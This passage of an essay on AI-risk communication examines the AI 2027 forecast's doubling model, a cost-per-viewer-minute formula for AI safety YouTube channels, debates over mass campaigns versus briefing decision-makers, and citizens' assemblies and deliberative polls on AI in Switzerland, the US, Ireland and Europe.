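Someone who reads only the story about OpenBrain and the spies also won't know which assumptions its dates depend on. A physicist who blogs as titotal examined the forecasting model that Kokotajlo's team had published alongside the story. In one version, the length of tasks AI could handle kept doubling, and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and a half, and even infinitely many doublings take only 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. This version predicts AI that can do tasks of any length within about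 four years, almost regardless of what AI can do at the start. The team had also given weight to slower curves, and it later replaced the model.

The title creates a similar problem. Kokotajlo never considered 2027 certain, and by November 2025 he thought 2030 more likely. Newspapers then reported that a leading expert had delayed his forecast of humanity's destruction. If 2027 passes without events like those in the story, many people will remember the date in the title but not how uncertain the forecast was.

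One known reader was the US vice-president, JD Vance, who mentioned the scenario in an interview in May 2025. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. In the story, fear of losing to China leads to disaster. Vance may have understood that and still considered China the greater danger. His answer shows that a campaign can reach the person it most needs to persuade and not persuade him. There is even less evidence about ordinary readers, since the survey at Soares' Harvard talk covered people who had come to hear him and didn't test their comprehension.

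### What a dollar buys on YouTube

Videos reach people who would never open a book about AI, and some are cheap to make. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund, an organisation that funds such projects, tried to work out which AI safety channels give donors the most for their money. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed this formula:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

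The three Q factors are scores:

- **Qa** is the value of the audience. A random person counts as 1, and an audience consisting only of the US president might count as a billion.
- **Qf** is how well the video conveys its message and how important that message is. The average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, counts as 1.
- **Qm** is how closely the message matches what the person doing the scoring wants to promote, from −1 to 1.

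Dividing the result by the cost of the videos gives a figure per dollar. Abramovitch estimated about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles from the views and length of each video, assuming that viewers watch a third of it. He knew of roughly $300,000 in grants over three years, so he estimated a total cost of $1 million over ten years, which gives 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar.

He scored Miles' audience at 12, and the fidelity score is 1 by definition. The combined score also appears to have been 12, because Michaël Trazzi, who runs a rival channel, complained that Abramovitch had rated Trazzi's videos at 0.2, 60 times lower than Miles'. If so, Qm was 1, and Miles produced about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The table shows how changing one input affects this figure.

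| Input | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Abramovitch's own figures | 379 |
| Costs of $300,000, counting only the known grants | 1,264 |
| Audience score of 4, which he gave the channel Rational Animations | 126 |
| Message score of 0.5, for someone who half agrees with Miles | 190 |
| Message score of −1, for someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible | −379 |

YouTube supplies the view counts and video lengths. The cost and the share watched are estimates, which creators can replace with real figures, as several did. Abramovitch says the Q scores are subjective and invites readers to enter their own, but these scores account for most of Miles' lead over advertising. He estimates that a dollar spent promoting a video buys about 8 minutes of viewing. Miles gets 31.6 minutes per dollar, about four times as many, and the audience score then multiplies that figure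 by 12.

Abramovitch defended that score in the discussion below *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a copy of the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had asked about 50 people, mostly at a shared workspace and a social evening in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Their answers are evidence that his videos have changed some careers. But people who found the videos dull or unconvincing are unlikely to have been at those places. Trazzi also pointed out that Miles was the first YouTuber in the field, so it isn't surprising that people there know his name.

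Even the measurable inputs, viewing time and cost, contained errors. Abramovitch estimated that Trazzi's TikTok clips produced 18 minutes of viewing per dollar. Trazzi added up the actual viewing time and, using the same cost figure, got 160 minutes per dollar. Rational Animations, which makes expensive cartoons, reported that it had spent nearly $4.4 million, well above the first estimate. It had the most views of any channel on the list but ranked eighth in views per dollar.

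A response titled *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. It is also a poor measure of whether they understand. In principle Qf covers understanding, since Abramovitch gives how well a video explains instrumental convergence as an example, but he scored it by watching the videos himself. A short quiz for viewers would have been more informative, and it could have shown whether they learn more from a clear ten-minute explanation than from an hour-long podcast.

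Funding still goes to projects that can attract attention. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, has announced a three-month paid course for 20 new video makers. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* justifies the course by estimating that a dollar buys about 120 minutes of viewing, which it calls "attention arbitrage".

### The public or the decision-makers

Campaigners disagree about whether to spend money on reaching the public. Those who want a mass campaign argue that most voters will give the subject a few minutes at best, so a message has to alarm them first and leave the explanation and caveats until they are listening. Some of them were angry with their allies over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They thought the title had finally caught the public's attention, and that safety researchers then wasted that attention by saying publicly that matters weren't so simple.

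They also doubt that politicians will act on a private briefing. Technology companies can pay for far more meetings than campaigners can, and a convinced minister may be out of office a year later. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and few voters noticed. Officials take little political risk by ignoring AI safety while so few voters treat it as a priority.

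One argument for focusing on decision-makers is that only a few hundred people write the laws. They need to know which systems a bill should cover, which they can't learn from a frightening slogan. They can also ask questions in a meeting, whereas a message to millions passes through headlines, which may present a request for a way to slow AI development as a demand to slow it.

People on this side also fear that a mass campaign would divide the parties, as happened with climate change. In the autumn of 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for public support before negotiations on a climate treaty. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign, and found that average opinion had hardly moved. But strong Democrats had moved towards the president's view and strong Republicans away from it. Fear of AI isn't yet as partisan, since equal shares of Trump and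 Harris voters think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Campaigners could lose that advantage if one party adopted the cause.

They also worry about credibility. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The book sold about two million copies. Famine on that scale never came, and opponents of environmental rules have quoted the prediction ever since. A campaign that tells everyone they will die takes the same risk. Supporters of blunt messages would answer that understating a danger you believe is real also damages credibility, because people can tell when someone is holding back.

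Soares makes a version of this argument about politicians, writing that elected officials take the danger more seriously when he states it plainly than when others present it timidly. If he is right, campaigners should be simple and emotional when they brief politicians, as well as when they address the public. But his evidence is his own experience, and any officials who disliked his manner may have been too polite to tell him.

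The two strategies can also support each other. An MP whom ControlAI has briefed may find the same argument in her constituents' emails. But the simple version can undermine the careful one. If a campaigner tells the MP that extinction is a serious possibility and her constituents write that it is certain, she has reason to doubt both.

### Forums in which citizens deliberate

Campaigners using either strategy assume they already know what people should think, but organisers of citizens' forums, at least in theory, do not. In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. Its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the assembly worked.

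The national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who got a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 offered to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 of these volunteers in a lottery, weighted to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and political views. The weighting helped with education, since university graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but 37.5% of the final group. But no lottery could correct for interest in the subject, because more than 97% of the people invited never volunteered.

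On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works, and the data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the Swiss parliament then discussed regulation and data security. The next day the citizens questioned Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that promotes technological expertise in Swiss politics. They spent the rest of the time choosing five issues, arguing over them in small groups and voting on the wording of 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and more money for sports clubs and theatres so that people keep meeting each other.

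Loss of control is not among the five issues, although 63% of those who answered the questionnaire had been very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The citizens did ask in their preamble for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. They may have considered jobs and fraud more urgent after hearing the evidence. They may also have chosen issues their speakers had covered. None of the speakers named in the report specialises in loss of control.

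Of the 40 citizens, 39 answered a final questionnaire, and on average they reported seeing AI more favourably than before. The deficit model predicts this result when people learn more about a technology. But the organisers report no test of knowledge and no comparison group, and the citizens had spent four days as guests of an AI research centre. One of their proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel steered, but people don't always notice when the choice of speakers influences them.

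Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a more experimental method called deliberative polling. Researchers survey a representative sample, give people balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then repeat the survey. For the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on software that makes decisions about matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The lab compared them with 273 other Americans and 67 other Coloradans who didn't take part, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news.

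The following month the lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profits checked the briefing material for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. After discussion they were open to such uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action. An ordinary poll might have recorded only their wariness and missed this condition, which is more useful to anyone writing rules.

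Meta, Microsoft and four other companies helped organise that forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions, which were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should stop building agents, and careful vetting of the briefing material can't make up for that omission.

These forums test the dialogue model because experts and citizens talk for long enough to learn something. The Swiss proposals suggest that citizens have something to contribute, since few safety researchers would have thought of funding sports clubs to keep people from depending on chatbots. Dialogue is also supposed to change the experts' views, but none of the organisers reports asking the speakers, before and after, which problems they thought were most important. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a forum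 does more than supply the public with facts.

It also matters whether anyone acts on what the citizens say. The Swiss organisers describe the 20 proposals as a basis for further discussion, and report no promise from any government to respond. In Ireland, a patients' organisation set up a jury of 24 citizens, which made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare, including strong regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has recommended an official assembly on AI. After an earlier citizens' assembly recommended ending Ireland's constitutional ban on most abortions, the government held a referendum in 2018, and voters agreed to end the ban.

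The European Commission has made a smaller commitment. About 150 randomly chosen people from all 27 EU countries gave it 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, after discussions that included AI. The Commission says these will inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Brussels' regional parliament goes further by putting 15 of its members in an assembly with 45 citizens, so some of the people who will vote on a proposal have helped write it. Elected politicians still make the final decision there, and Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) found that most supporters of such assemblies think politicians should.

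The greatest drawback of citizens' assemblies is that they reach few people. If each day of the Swiss assembly lasted seven hours, its 40 members spent a combined total of about 67,000 minutes on AI. Viewers have spent roughly 470 times as long watching Robert Miles's videos. Time in the assembly was surely more valuable, because people could ask questions and had to defend their answers, but almost none of the around two million people in French-speaking Switzerland took part.

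One way to include more people is to let software run the discussions. Stanford's forum on AI agents used an online platform with an AI-assisted moderator, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether discussions moderated this way can have the same effects as meetings in person. If they can, thousands of groups could meet at once. Some citizens might object to an AI system managing their discussion of whether to trust AI, and the Swiss participants stressed that they had deliberated without AI.

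Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* proposes another route, making local assemblies a regular part of international talks on AI. Even then, most people would hear about an assembly only from a neighbour or a news report. Supporters in Brussels hope that hearing about one this way is enough to make people feel politicians listen to them. It might well build trust, but people who hear only the final proposals won't have heard the arguments behind them.
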